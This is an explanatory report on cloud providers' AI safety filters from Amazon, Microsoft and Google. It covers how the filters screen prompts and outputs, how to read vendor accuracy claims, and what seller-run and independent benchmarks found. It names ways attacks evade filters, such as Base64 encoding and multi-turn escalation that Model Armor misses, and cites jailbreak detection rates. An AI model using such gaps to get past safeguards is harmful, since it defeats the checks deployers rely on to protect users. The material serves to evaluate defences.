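# Do cloud providers' AI safety services reduce incidents, and how can their claims be checked?

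## What the services do and what "reducing incidents" would mean

Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the three largest cloud companies, sell ready-made tools that check what people type into an AI application and what the application writes back. These tools are safety services, also known in the industry as guardrails. They are separate from the language model, the software that generates the answers. They mainly use classifiers, programs that each score text for one kind of problem, such as hate speech or a payment card number. The provider is the company that sells the service. The deployer is the customer who builds an application with it and offers that application to users, such as a shop with a support chatbot.

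Deployers buy these services hoping to have fewer incidents. An incident is an event in a running application that harmed a person or organisation, or nearly did, such as a chatbot giving a customer false advice that cost money or passing one customer's address to another. A flagged message is not in itself an incident. When someone types an insult at a shop's chatbot and gets a stock refusal, a filter has been triggered, but usually no one has been harmed or nearly harmed. Good evidence that a service sorts harmful text from harmless text can therefore leave open whether switching it on reduces the number of people who come to harm.

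### The three services

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, calls its service Amazon Bedrock Guardrails. Bedrock is the platform where AWS customers rent language models. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists six safeguards, which a deployer can switch on singly or together. Four filter unwanted content. The other two check an answer's accuracy, one by comparing it with a source text and the other, called Automated Reasoning checks, by testing it against logical rules. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, deployers can also use the service with models that run elsewhere, including those of OpenAI and Google.

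Microsoft's AI safety services have several names, and customers mix them up. In *What is the architectural relationship between Azure AI Content Safety* (Jonathan, 2026), a customer asked on Microsoft's forum how the products fit together. A staff moderator replied that Azure AI Content Safety provides the detectors, which Foundry Guardrails applies automatically to a model or agent. (Foundry is Microsoft's platform for building AI applications.) A newer name, Foundry Safety, covers both. Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* (November 2026) also includes under that name a tool that attacks a deployer's application to find its weak points, a set of evaluators and a compliance dashboard.

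Google splits the work between two products. Model Armor screens prompts and responses for applications on any cloud, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*. It does not check answers against their sources. Deployers can do that with the check grounding API in Google's Agent Search (an API is an interface through which one program calls another), which scores from 0 to 1 how well a supplied set of texts supports an answer.

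In the comparison below, a prompt attack is text written to make a model break its instructions or safety rules, whether a user types it or someone hides it in a document the model will read. Groundedness means that the source text supplied with an answer supports every statement in the answer.

| What the service screens for | Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Azure AI Content Safety and Foundry Guardrails | Google Cloud |
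|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct | Hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm | Hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit and dangerous content, child sexual abuse material |
| Prompt attacks | Yes | Yes ("Prompt Shields") | Yes |
| Personal data | Yes, including patterns the deployer defines | Yes, in preview | Yes, through Google's Sensitive Data Protection |
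| The deployer's own rules | Denied topics, word lists | Custom categories, blocklists | Custom topics |
| Groundedness | Yes, plus the check against logical rules | Yes, in preview | Yes, as a separate product |
| Other | | Copyrighted text and code; agent actions that stray from the task | Malicious web links |

The rows group together features that the providers define differently. Microsoft has a category for self-harm and Amazon has none by that name, so a deployer whose users may be in distress cannot assume that "harmful content" covers the same things in both services. "Preview" means that the provider has released a feature for trial but does not yet consider it finished.

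### One message through the pipeline

For example, a customer might tell an online shop's support chatbot that their kettle arrived broken, give their card number and ask when they will get their money back. The shop's application passes the message to the safety service. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the service checks the message against all the shop's configured input filters in parallel, which keeps the delay short. The personal data filter detects the card number, and the hate and violence filters detect nothing.

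The next step depends on the shop's settings. If the shop has chosen to block, the customer sees a message the shop wrote in advance instead of an answer from the model. Google Cloud gives nearly the same example, with "Avoid sharing sensitive financial details" as a possible reply. If the shop has chosen to mask, the service removes the number from the text and sends the rest to the model.

Suppose the shop masks the card number. The application looks up the shop's refund policy and sends it to the model with the masked message. The model's reply states that the money will arrive within three days, but the policy specifies fourteen. At the output check, the content filters again find nothing, because the reply is polite and contains no personal data. If the shop has switched on a groundedness check, it can catch the error, and the customer then gets another preset message instead of the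 wrong date. If there is no such check, or it misses the mismatch, the reply passes unchanged. A safety service can thus flag the customer's harmless slip with a card number and still miss a false promise that may end in a dispute.

An agent, meaning an AI system that can act through other software, needs more checkpoints. If the chatbot can issue the refund itself, a deployer may also want to screen the instruction it sends to the payment system and the response it gets back. Microsoft's Foundry Guardrails can intervene at four points: the user's input, the call to a tool, the tool's response and the final output. The two tool checks are still in preview. Amazon added checks on agents' actions in June 2026 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026).

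A safety service can be switched on without ever blocking a message, so a deployer's statement that it is on doesn't show that it stops anything. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) describes an interface that only detects. It returns a score between 0 and 1 for each check. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* explains that the interface neither blocks nor redacts anything, so the deployer's own code has to do that. The "inspect only" mode of Google's Model Armor logs violations and lets the traffic through. Even in "inspect and block" mode, Model Armor returns a verdict, and the application or platform that called it must carry out the block. Microsoft's "annotate" setting for models labels the text but doesn't block or change it. These modes are useful, mainly for testing a filter before it can affect users.

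### Who sets the thresholds and who sees the logs

The threshold is the score above which the service blocks or flags an item. The deployer sets it within the provider's limits. Foundry assigns a default guardrail to every model, and Microsoft lets only approved customers turn the harm filters off completely. Google's filter for child sexual abuse material cannot be turned off. In a large company, someone outside the team that built the chatbot may make these choices. Since April 2026, a central security team can impose one set of safeguards on all of a company's AWS accounts (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards*, 2026). Microsoft and Google both let administrators set minimum safeguards.

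Microsoft grades content by severity, as safe, low, medium or high, so a threshold of "high" blocks only the most severe material. Google's Model Armor uses confidence levels instead. At "High", it flags only text that it scores as almost certain to be a violation, however mild or serious. A veiled but serious threat could rank high in severity and low in confidence, so two deployers who both report a setting of "high" may be filtering for different things.

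Google Cloud says its "Low and above" setting catches the most but carries a high risk of blocking harmless text, and advises against it for general content categories. It suggests starting with "High" for hate speech and harassment and with a medium setting for prompt attacks. For groundedness, Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* gives a default citation threshold of 0.6, which the deployer can set anywhere from 0 to 1 to require stronger or weaker support for each claim.

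Any logs that exist belong largely to the deployer. Model Armor keeps no content after analysing it unless the deployer turns on Google's logging service, and the records then go to a destination the deployer chooses. Without logging, the deployer cannot later use Google's records to find out what the filter caught. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* describes a monitoring page that shows customers how flags divide by category and severity.

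### Four measures and a threshold

Suppose the shop's chatbot receives 1,000 messages in a day, and careful human readers would call 20 of them harmful. The shop's safety service flags 65 of the 1,000. These numbers are invented, but their proportions are plausible.

| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

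Prevalence is the share of all traffic that is harmful (20 of 1,000, or 2%). The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful items that the service flags (16 of 20, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags (49 of 980, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged items that are actually harmful (16 of 65, or about 25%). The same four measures apply to a groundedness check, with "unsupported" in place of "harmful".

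An 80% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate sound respectable, and yet three of every four customers whom this service stops have done nothing wrong. The cause is the low prevalence. With prevalence *p*, detection rate *d* and false positive rate *f*,

precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The same service's precision rises to 94% on a collection of texts in which half are harmful, and falls to about 3% on traffic with 2 harmful messages in 1,000. Detection rate and false positive rate can stay the same from one setting to another if the messages are similar, but precision can do so only if the prevalence of harmful messages is also the same.

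Moving the threshold changes every measure in the table except prevalence. If the shop raises it, the service might flag 12 of the harmful messages and 10 of the harmless ones. Detection then drops to 60%, the false positive rate drops to 1%, and precision rises to 55%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a missed message harms the shop and its customers compared with a wrongly blocked one, which none of these measures show.

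### From a flag to a harm avoided

For the service to prevent an incident, six things must all be true of some harmful item.

1. The item reaches the service. If the shop screens only what customers type, an instruction hidden in a document that the chatbot fetches never comes before a filter.
2. The service detects it, which is to say that its score passes the threshold.
3. The application acts on the flag. In a detect-only or logging mode it may not.
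4. The model would not have refused anyway. Developers train most current models to turn down many harmful requests, and AWS itself presents Guardrails as an additional layer on top of what a model already has. The fair comparison is with the same model and its own safeguards, since nobody would otherwise be running a model stripped of them.
5. The user does not get the same result another way, by rewording the request, trying a different chatbot or using a search engine.
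6. The output would have caused harm. Plenty of text that breaks a content policy would have hurt no one: a bored teenager coaxes a swear word out of a shop's chatbot and closes the window.

Benchmarks test only detection. A benchmark is a fixed collection of texts that people have labelled in advance. The tester feeds each text to the service and counts how many it flags. This doesn't test whether harmful content would reach the service in real use, or what happens after the service flags it. AWS advertises that Guardrails blocks up to 88% of harmful content, but that figure, whatever its basis, also doesn't measure how many people were harmed.

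An example with invented numbers shows how a service can detect most harmful requests and still prevent little harm. Suppose 90 of 100 harmful requests reach the service. It detects 80% of them, or 72, and the application acts on 60. The model would have refused 40 of those 60 anyway, and half of the remaining 20 users get what they wanted elsewhere. Of the last 10 outputs, one would have done real harm, so the service prevents one harm per hundred harmful requests. Raising the detection rate to 90% would increase that proportionally, to slightly more than one. If the application ignored the service's flags, the service would prevent no harm at any detection rate.

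A deployer with real figures could not simply multiply averages in this way, because the links depend on one another. Crude requests are probably the easiest for a filter to catch and also the ones a model is most likely to refuse. Where that holds, a service with a high overall detection rate adds little, because it mostly catches requests the model would have refused anyway. The deployer would need each link's rate among items that got through all the earlier links, and measuring that requires a running application.

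The conditions in the chain also change with the type of check. When a chatbot invents a refund date, there is no harmful request for the model to refuse, so the fourth condition becomes whether the model would have given the wrong date without the check, and the sixth becomes whether the customer would have relied on it. When personal data leaks, one disclosure may be all the harm, and it matters little that someone could have found the data elsewhere with effort.

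The assessment should also count harm from wrongful blocks. A customer who asks to change her delivery address because of a violent partner may trigger a violence filter and get a stock refusal. If she comes to harm because nobody dealt with her message, the service has contributed to an incident. A deployer would want to know the net change in harm, or the harms prevented minus those the blocking caused.

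### Who is responsible for which part

The provider builds, runs and updates the classifiers, so it is mainly responsible for detection. The deployer decides which checks to run, where to put them and what thresholds to set. According to the moderator who replied to Jonathan, a customer who calls Azure AI Content Safety directly decides when to call it, what to check and how to handle the result. Foundry Guardrails takes over enforcement, but the customer still has to define and attach the policy. Refusal depends on the company that trained the model, which may be neither the provider nor the deployer. None of them controls what a determined user finds elsewhere.

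All three providers expect deployers to do their own testing, though their contracts may add other terms. Microsoft tells customers to do this in all cases, and Google recommends testing with a representative set of prompts and responses that includes known good and bad examples. AWS gives the same advice because it updates the models behind its filters from time to time, and the updates take effect without any action by the customer. A shop that tested its chatbot in March may be running a different classifier by June under the same settings.

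## How to read a vendor's safety figures

Deployers usually see a seller's figures for a safety service before they test it. The three cloud providers and smaller companies that sell competing filters all publish such figures. A typical one is a single percentage, such as "blocks up to 88% of harmful content". Advertisements tend to leave out the details needed to judge whether 88% is good.

### Seven questions to ask

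1. What does the figure measure? A detection rate means little without the false positive rate from the same test, because a filter that flags every message detects everything.
2. Which texts did the tester use, and who labelled them? Filters handle some attacks and languages better than others, and careful readers disagree about what is harmful.
3. What share of the texts was harmful? Accuracy and precision both change with prevalence, even when the filter stays the same.
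4. Which threshold and settings did the tester choose? This includes which filters were on and which version of the product was running.
5. What is the comparison? "Blocks more" could mean more than no filter, more than the model's own refusals, or more than a rival product that nobody tuned.
6. When did the test take place? Providers update their filters, so a figure can outlast the product it described.
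7. Can someone else repeat the test? That takes the texts, the labels, the settings and the product version.

### Amazon's content-filter claim

Amazon's best-known figure was originally a comparison with models that the company did not name. In its April 2024 launch post, *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock now available with new safety filters*, AWS wrote that the service helps customers block "as much as 85% more harmful content" than some models on Bedrock block by themselves.

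The sentence would have two readings even if AWS named the models. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 harmful requests. Literally, 85% more than 40 is 74. If AWS meant that the service blocks 85% of the harmful requests the model lets through, the total is 91. The literal reading is also impossible for a model that already refuses more than 54 of 100, since 85% more would exceed 100.

Some press reports soon left out the comparison. The journalist Ghoshal, covering the launch, reported the company as saying that the service could block up to 85% of harmful content, which would give a third number, 85, for the model above. In July 2024, BigDATAwire's *Amazon Expands Guardrails Feature for Bedrock* (2024) kept the word "more", while TechRepublic's *AWS Summit* quoted an AWS speaker who left it out.

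AWS dropped the comparison in March 2025, when it added image filters. In *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters* (2025), it wrote that the service helps customers "block up to 88% of harmful multi modal content" (text and images), which describes a detection rate. The following month, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enhances generative AI application safety with new capabilities*, AWS wrote that the service detects such content "with up to 88% accuracy".

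Accuracy is a different measure. It is the share of all items, harmful and harmless, that a filter sorts correctly. With prevalence *p*, detection rate *d* and false positive rate *f*,

accuracy = *pd* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*).

If 120 of a shop's 1,000 messages are harmful, a filter that flags nothing blocks no harmful content but is still 88% accurate, because it sorts the other 880 messages correctly. A filter that blocks 88% of the harmful messages and half of the harmless ones is only about 55% accurate.

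If both of AWS's statements described the same test, and the test included harmless items, *f* would have to be 12% under the formula. The shop would be turning away roughly one in eight of its harmless customers. If the test had only harmful items, accuracy and detection rate would be the same number, and the test could not measure false positives. AWS may have used "accuracy" loosely, but a buyer can't tell from the wording.

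The words "up to" weaken both claims further, because they only set a maximum. The 88% could come from the best category, the best language, the easiest dataset or the most sensitive threshold. A filter that caught 88% of sexual images and 50% of insults would fit the claim. A deployer who measured 60% on its own traffic could not show that AWS was wrong. AWS also uses "up to" for the 99% accuracy it advertises for its Automated Reasoning checks.

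AWS appears not to have published a method or dataset behind the 88%. The announcement, the April post and the product page give no sample size, threshold or false positive rate. AWS's launch tutorial, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails image content filters provide industry leading safeguards* (2025), shows the filter blocking an image because it detects violence with medium confidence, but one blocked image can't support a percentage. Mozilla.ai, which maintains a catalogue of guardrails with published or measured results, had no benchmark results on its page for *Bedrock Guardrails* in August 2026. Adversa AI, a company that sells security testing, repeated the 88% and added "That number is real", without a test to support it.

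### The figures behind Amazon's newer filters

AWS published much more useful numbers a few months later. In June 2025 it released a second version of its filters, called the Standard tier. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025), this version handles typing errors better and supports up to 60 languages. A longer AWS post, *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, reports over 78% recall and over 88% balanced accuracy for the 14 most common languages.

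Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the harmful items a filter flags and the harmless items it lets through. As a formula it is (*d* + 1 − *f*)/2, which AWS includes in its sample code. Prevalence does not affect it, and a filter that flags nothing scores 50%, so it avoids the main trap of plain accuracy. Since AWS gave both the balanced accuracy and the detection rate, a reader can work out the false positive rate it left out:

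*f* = 1 + 0.78 − 2 × 0.88 = 0.02, or about 2%.

AWS rounded its figures, so the true value could be anywhere from 0 to about 3%, which is a respectable result. But a 78% detection rate misses 22 of every 100 harmful items, nearly twice the 12 that a reader would expect from "blocks 88%". AWS does not say whether the 88% in its advertising is related to this 88%.

The post still leaves several of the seven questions unanswered. AWS credits the figures to "our tests" without naming the data. It claims gains of 33–49% in recall over unnamed competitors. For prompt attacks, it reports a 30% improvement in recall over the older Classic tier without giving the starting level. If AWS means percentage points, detection could have risen from 30% to 60% or from 65% to 95%, a big difference to a deployer.

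AWS left existing customers on the Classic tier unless they chose to switch. A customer that set up its filters in early 2025 and never changed them may therefore still be using Classic, which did worse than the Standard tier in AWS's own tests. The 88% claim is older than the Standard tier but was still on the product page in April 2026. A buyer reading it then could not tell which tier it described, if either.

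### What providers disclose about testing

A buyer looking for a vendor's test method might do better with technical documentation than with advertising. For some of its products, AWS publishes AI Service Cards, which it describes as a single place to find a product's intended uses, limitations, design choices and advice on getting the best performance. According to Barking Iguana's *Flash Card*, a study guide written with AI help, the cards include measured fairness results on a dataset that the card describes, and one covers Amazon's tool for detecting toxic speech in audio. There appears to be no card for Bedrock Guardrails, although AWS uses the format for this closely related product. In its documentation for the Guardrails filters, *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*, AWS calls the Standard tier "more robust" and describes the difference in words rather than figures.

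The November 2024 version of Microsoft's *Transparency Note* on Azure AI Content Safety states that "there's no universally applicable estimate of accuracy" because performance depends on the customer's use and data. This is partly right, since precision on one customer's traffic is a poor guide to precision on another's. But Microsoft could still report detection and false positive rates on a dataset it described, and the note gives neither. It explains the two kinds of error with invented sentences, such as "you are a good person" wrongly flagged as hate. Its list of limitations is more helpful, because it names the eight languages the service supported at the time and warns that results are more accurate for shorter texts.

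Google Cloud rates Model Armor's risk of false positives in words, as "very low" at the high-confidence setting, "moderate" at the middle one and "high" at the most sensitive. A buyer can use these ratings to rank the settings but not to predict how many harmless messages the filter will wrongly flag. If a shop receives 980 harmless messages a day, the filter would wrongly flag about one of them if "very low" means 0.1%, and about 20 if it means 2%.

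Google is much more specific about what Model Armor cannot do. The service examines each prompt and response separately, without considering earlier messages in the conversation. It also doesn't decode Base64, a common way of encoding text as letters and digits. An attacker who spreads a request over several innocent-looking messages, or encodes it, may get past Model Armor at any threshold. These limits are more useful to a deployer than an unexplained percentage, because the deployer can use them to choose particular attacks to test.

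### Tests by competing sellers

Smaller companies publish numbers that the cloud providers leave out, including detection and false positive rates for named products. These numbers come from seller-run tests, in which a company compares its own product with others. The company chooses the texts, labels and settings, and decides whether to publish the results. A seller whose product came third would have little reason to publish, so buyers would mostly see tests that the seller won, even if the products were equally good.

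The vendors GuardionAI, NeuralTrust, DKnownAI, Lakera and Alice each rank their own product first. Enkrypt AI's study of cloud filters, discussed below, does not name the company's own product among those tested.

GuardionAI's *Prompt Security Leaderboard* shows how one score can hide a trade-off. It compares prompt-attack filters, with each product at medium to medium-high sensitivity. The first three columns of figures below are GuardionAI's. The last two apply its rates to a shop that receives 20 attacks and 980 harmless messages in a day.

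| Product | Detection rate | False positive rate | F1 | Attacks caught, of 20 | Harmless messages flagged, of 980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardionAI ModernGuard | 84.6% | 16.3% | 86.3% | 17 | 160 |
| Azure Prompt Shields | 27.9% | 2.4% | 43.0% | 6 | 24 |
| Google Model Armor | 10.7% | 4.7% | 18.7% | 2 | 46 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 5.7% | 0.3% | 10.8% | 1 | 3 |

GuardionAI ranks the tools by F1, a single score that combines precision and detection rate (twice their product, divided by their sum). Its own tool scores twice as high as Azure's. In the shop, it would catch 11 more attacks a day than Azure's but wrongly flag 136 more harmless messages. That trade-off could be worthwhile for an agent that can move money, but not for a chatbot that only answers product questions.

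F1 also depends on prevalence, the share of test items that are attacks. GuardionAI doesn't state the prevalence in its test, but the precision, detection and false positive rates it gives imply about 58%. On such data, a filter that flagged every message would have an F1 of about 73%, well above all three cloud services. When most test items are attacks, a filter can get a high F1 by flagging freely, but few deployers have traffic like that.

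The different thresholds do not explain the whole gap. If Azure's filter flagged extra messages at random until its false positive rate also reached 16.3%, its detection rate would rise to only about 38%, far below ModernGuard's 84.6%. ModernGuard therefore separates attacks from harmless messages better on this data, but it is unclear how closely GuardionAI's data resembles anyone else's. The leaderboard also lists products from Lakera, ProtectAI, Meta and Alibaba in fifth to eighth place without scores, so ModernGuard came first of four scored products.

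Similar arithmetic can recover a number a seller leaves out. Alice highlights its filter's precision of 0.890, F1 of 0.857 and false positive rate of 5.4%. Those figures imply a detection rate of about 83%, so roughly one attack in six got through.

NeuralTrust published a more detailed comparison in July 2026, using 21,600 prompts in nine languages. Half were jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model break its safety rules. NeuralTrust reports that its own filter detected 92.0% of the jailbreaks, Amazon's up to 74.1% and Azure's 33.0%. Filters with different thresholds should be compared at the same false positive rate, which is the share of harmless prompts they wrongly flag. NeuralTrust says it compared them "at matched false-positive rates", but its table gives a rate of 2.3% for its own filter and 0.0% for both cloud services. Even at the strictest setting it reports, its filter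 wrongly flagged 2.1%. To match the cloud services, NeuralTrust would need a setting that flagged almost no harmless prompts. Its filter would then detect less than 92% of jailbreaks, but the table does not show how much less.

The results for toxic text are much closer. NeuralTrust's least sensitive setting detected 88.6% with 1.5% false positives, while Amazon's most sensitive setting detected 88.1% with 0.0%. NeuralTrust calls these two detection rates "essentially level" and claims a lead only for its more sensitive settings, which wrongly flagged 2.4% and 3.4% of harmless text. On these numbers, a deployer worried about blocking harmless customers could reasonably prefer Amazon's filter.

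NeuralTrust built the test around its own categories of attack and acknowledges that this gives it a "home-field advantage". The advantage is larger for its separate filter against instructions hidden in documents, because NeuralTrust tested that filter on held-back examples from the same collection it used for training. Its detection rate was 99.8% overall, but 81.1% for instructions hidden in pages that a web-browsing agent reads.

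DKnownAI's test shows how much a vendor's safety figures depend on how the test items are labelled. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, drew 1,018 items from eight public datasets whose creators had labelled every item harmful. Staff at the company that makes DKnownAI Guard then relabelled the items and judged 166 to be harmless. On the new labels, DKnownAI detected 96.5% of the harmful items, Lakera 95.3%, Amazon 87.2% and Azure 83.9%. DKnownAI also let through the most harmless items, 150 of the 166, but Amazon let through 149.

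Restoring the original labels lowers every detection rate by 11 to 14 percentage points. DKnownAI drops to 82.3% and Amazon to 74.7%, and DKnownAI's lead over Lakera shrinks from ten items to five. The ranking stays the same, but the choice of labels changed each score by about as much as the gap between the best product and the worst. The relabelling may well have been sensible, since public attack datasets contain many items that would not concern a real business.

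Enkrypt AI's study is the hardest to assess. According to the company's announcement, carried by Journal of Cyber Policy as *Enkrypt AI report reveals vulnerabilities in Azure, AWS, and Meta AI*, Azure's and Meta's filters let over half of the threats through. Enkrypt AI's page for the study, *When Guardrails Bend*, mentions 2,160 attack attempts but gives no results, and readers have to request the report. Attacks alone can't measure false positives, so the "over half" figure could describe a filter that wrongly blocks many harmless prompts or very few. Enkrypt AI also has a commercial interest in the results, and its *AI Research* page advertises separate comparisons of its own product with Azure's and Amazon's.

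### Why one service scores both 6% and 87%

The detection rate of Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails ranges from 5.7% to 87.2% in these tests, so a deployer who read only one of them could conclude that the service is almost useless or quite good.

| Test | Harmful share of items | What counted as a detection | Amazon: detected (false positives) | Azure: detected (false positives) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
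| GuardionAI | About 58% | Prompt-attack or jailbreak filter only | 5.7% (0.3%) | 27.9% (2.4%) |
| NeuralTrust, jailbreaks | 50% | A jailbreak flag; three thresholds for Amazon | 44.8% to 74.1% (0.0%) | 33.0% (0.0%) |
| Li and colleagues | 84% | Any content or prompt-attack filter | 87.2% (10.2%) | 83.9% (14.5%) |

The threshold accounts for part of the range. On identical prompts, NeuralTrust found that Amazon's filter detected 44.8% of jailbreaks when only high-confidence flags counted, and 74.1% when low-confidence flags counted too. The effect was far larger for Azure's toxicity filter, whose detection rate was 84.0% when flags of low severity and above counted, 26.9% from medium severity, and 3.6% at high severity only. Two testers could therefore honestly report 84% and 4% for the same Azure filter on the same texts. NeuralTrust had no reason to favour one Azure setting over another,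 so this comparison is probably more trustworthy than its ranking of Azure against NeuralTrust's own filter.

Thresholds cannot explain Amazon's 5.7%, however, because even the strictest setting in NeuralTrust's test caught 44.8%. Results also depend on which filters are used. GuardionAI switched on only the filters for prompt injection and jailbreaks. Li and colleagues counted an item as blocked if it triggered any filter, including those for hate, violence and sexual content. Their data included plain requests for harmful content, which those filters are designed to catch. Counting every filter raises the detection rate and usually the false positive rate. Amazon's false positive rate was 10.2% in their test, although their harmless items were also unusually hard to classify because all of them came from datasets of harmful text.

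The mix of attacks in a test may matter most. In NeuralTrust's test, Amazon's filter at its most sensitive setting caught 98% of attempts to make a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions, but only 40% of attacks written as fragments or templates. A tester could get either result by choosing one kind of attack. GuardionAI's test included conversations that begin harmlessly and escalate over several messages, and attacks that software rewrites repeatedly until they work. Google's Model Armor doesn't store earlier messages, so it would be less likely to catch the escalating conversations unless the tester sent the whole exchange in one request. GuardionAI doesn't explain how it sent them.

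The product version is another possible cause. Neither GuardionAI nor Li and colleagues state which of Amazon's two tiers they tested, even though AWS reports a large difference between them on prompt attacks. GuardionAI's table is also undated, so it may describe filters that AWS has since replaced. An error in setting up a rival's product would also produce a very low score, and the published table doesn't rule that out.

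Measuring how much each of these causes contributed requires running the same texts through the same service and changing one setting at a time. That requires access to the texts, and sellers disagree about whether to release them. Lakera, which sells a prompt-attack filter, argues in *Assessing GenAI Security Solutions in the Wild with PINT* that companies have tuned their products so heavily to the public datasets that high scores on those datasets no longer show an effective defence. Its own test has 3,007 English inputs, some from a private collection, and Lakera states that it never trains its filter directly on the inputs. Lakera's filter leads its *PINT Benchmark* with 98.1%, followed by Amazon's with 92.8%, though the two tests were eight months apart.

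Guardrails AI, which is unconnected with Amazon's similarly named product, released both the data and the code for its benchmark, according to *The Most Comprehensive AI Guardrails Benchmark Is Here*. Outsiders can rerun the test and find its mistakes, but any vendor can also train on it. A private test avoids that problem only if someone other than the vendor holds the test data.

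## Independent tests of content and prompt-attack filters

Researchers who sell none of the products they compare have less reason to favour one, but their results still depend on the texts, labels and thresholds they choose. In the sellers' tests, Amazon's detection rate ranged from 6% to 87%, partly because of such choices. Four independent research papers from 2025 and 2026 test services from the large cloud providers. Three include Azure AI Content Safety, one includes Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, and none includes Google's Model Armor. The earliest paper covers older products from all three companies.

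### Hate speech in users' posts

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) tested five commercial services that score text for hate speech and other abuse. Websites use such services to screen comments and posts. The researchers, based mostly at universities and research institutes in Berlin, sent more than five million queries to Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective API, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw.

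The error rates below are for three older cloud products, not the ones the providers now sell for screening AI applications. Azure Content Moderator, for example, was the predecessor of Azure AI Content Safety. But the test is by far the largest of the four, and it shows which kinds of text cause errors.

Hartmann and colleagues used four public datasets. Two contain mostly explicit hate speech, such as slurs and threats. The other two focus on implicit hate speech, which belittles a group through stereotypes, sarcasm or coded language, often without any offensive words. The team ran the main tests in March and April 2024 and got consistent results when they repeated them in June and July. Each table cell gives the detection rate, followed by the false positive rate in brackets.

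| Dataset | Kind of hate speech | Amazon Comprehend | Google Natural Language | Azure Content Moderator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Explicit, longer texts | 91.9% (7.5%) | 98.2% (58.4%) | 71.9% (20.4%) |
| HateXplain | Explicit, short texts | 80.0% (44.2%) | 96.0% (76.8%) | 89.7% (61.2%) |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Implicit, written by people | 74.9% (12.9%) | 77.6% (50.3%) | 58.0% (32.0%) |
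| ToxiGen | Implicit, partly machine-written | 48.1% (7.2%) | 64.5% (39.1%) | 36.1% (16.4%) |

Amazon's service missed 8.1% of the hate speech in Civil Comments and 51.9% in ToxiGen. It had more trouble telling ToxiGen's implicit hate speech apart from harmless text. A higher threshold for flagging text cannot explain the extra misses, because the false positive rate was almost the same on both datasets.

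Of these three products, Google's had the highest detection rate on every dataset, but only because it flagged so much content, including more than half of the harmless comments in Civil Comments.

Some of the errors came from the threshold and others from the underlying scores. To separate the two, Hartmann and colleagues also calculated AUC, the probability that a service gives a randomly chosen hateful text a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC does not depend on the threshold, and random scores would give 50%. On ToxiGen, Perspective API detected only 24.6% of hate speech, about half as much as Amazon, but its AUC was slightly higher, at 82.9% against 79.2%. Perspective API ranked the texts well, so a lower threshold would have caught much more of the hate speech. Google's Natural Language API had an AUC of 52.2% on HateXplain, so no threshold could have made it useful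 there.

False positives also affected some groups of people more than others. One part of ToxiGen had 200 hateful and 200 harmless texts about Jewish people. Google's Natural Language API flagged 385 of the 400, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the harmless ones. The researchers also swapped the names of groups in neutral sentences, measured how much the scores changed, and found that the services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. The services also tended to flag replies that argued against hate speech, and slurs that members of a group used about themselves.

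An overall false positive rate can hide this kind of error because it averages over all harmless text. If a charity runs a chatbot for disabled people, many users will mention disability in ordinary questions, and the charity would need to know how often the filter blocks those questions in particular.

### BELLS-O: requests for harmful content

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a more recent benchmark, covers 33 filters from 17 developers. The researchers worked with the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, an AI safety organisation in Paris, and received a grant from the UK AI Security Institute. None of them works for a company that sells filters. They measured detection rate, false positive rate, delay and cost separately, because a single combined score would hide which filter suits a particular application. GuardBench, an earlier open benchmark, combines 40 safety datasets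 but reports neither delay nor cost.

The benchmark compares two types of filter. The first is a specialised filter, a model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The second is a general-purpose language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, given a short instruction to answer 1 for harmful text and 0 for harmless text. The previous version of the benchmark, BELLS, found that general models used this way outperformed commercial filters.

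Only one of the 33 filters is a safety service from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. It appears in the results as "analyze-text", which the table of systems identifies as the text analysis function of Azure AI Content Safety. Google is listed as the developer of ShieldGemma, a small filter that anyone can download, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model.

For the main test, Waibl and colleagues assembled 1,100 harmful requests, 100 in each of 11 categories, and 300 harmless ones. They wrote some themselves, took some from existing datasets and generated the rest with a language model. Two of the researchers approved every request and excluded borderline cases, so the test measures performance on clear examples.

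Azure detected 52.9% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 5 of the 300 harmless ones (1.7%). Of the 24 systems, only ShieldGemma detected a smaller share of harmful requests. The paper calls the Azure result "indicative" because quota limits allowed only one run, while other systems had five. The single run is probably a minor weakness, since repeated runs of the other systems gave nearly identical results. The limited number of requests creates more uncertainty, and the 95% interval for Azure's detection rate is 50.0% to 55.8%.

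The overall figure is misleading for another reason, which the results by category make clear.

| Category | Azure's detection rate | Average of all 24 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 93% | 87% |
| Hate speech | 90% | 73% |
| Self-harm | 90% | 78% |
| Harm to minors | 88% | 91% |
| Physical harm | 74% | 90% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 51% | 91% |
| Other illegal activities | 29% | 87% |
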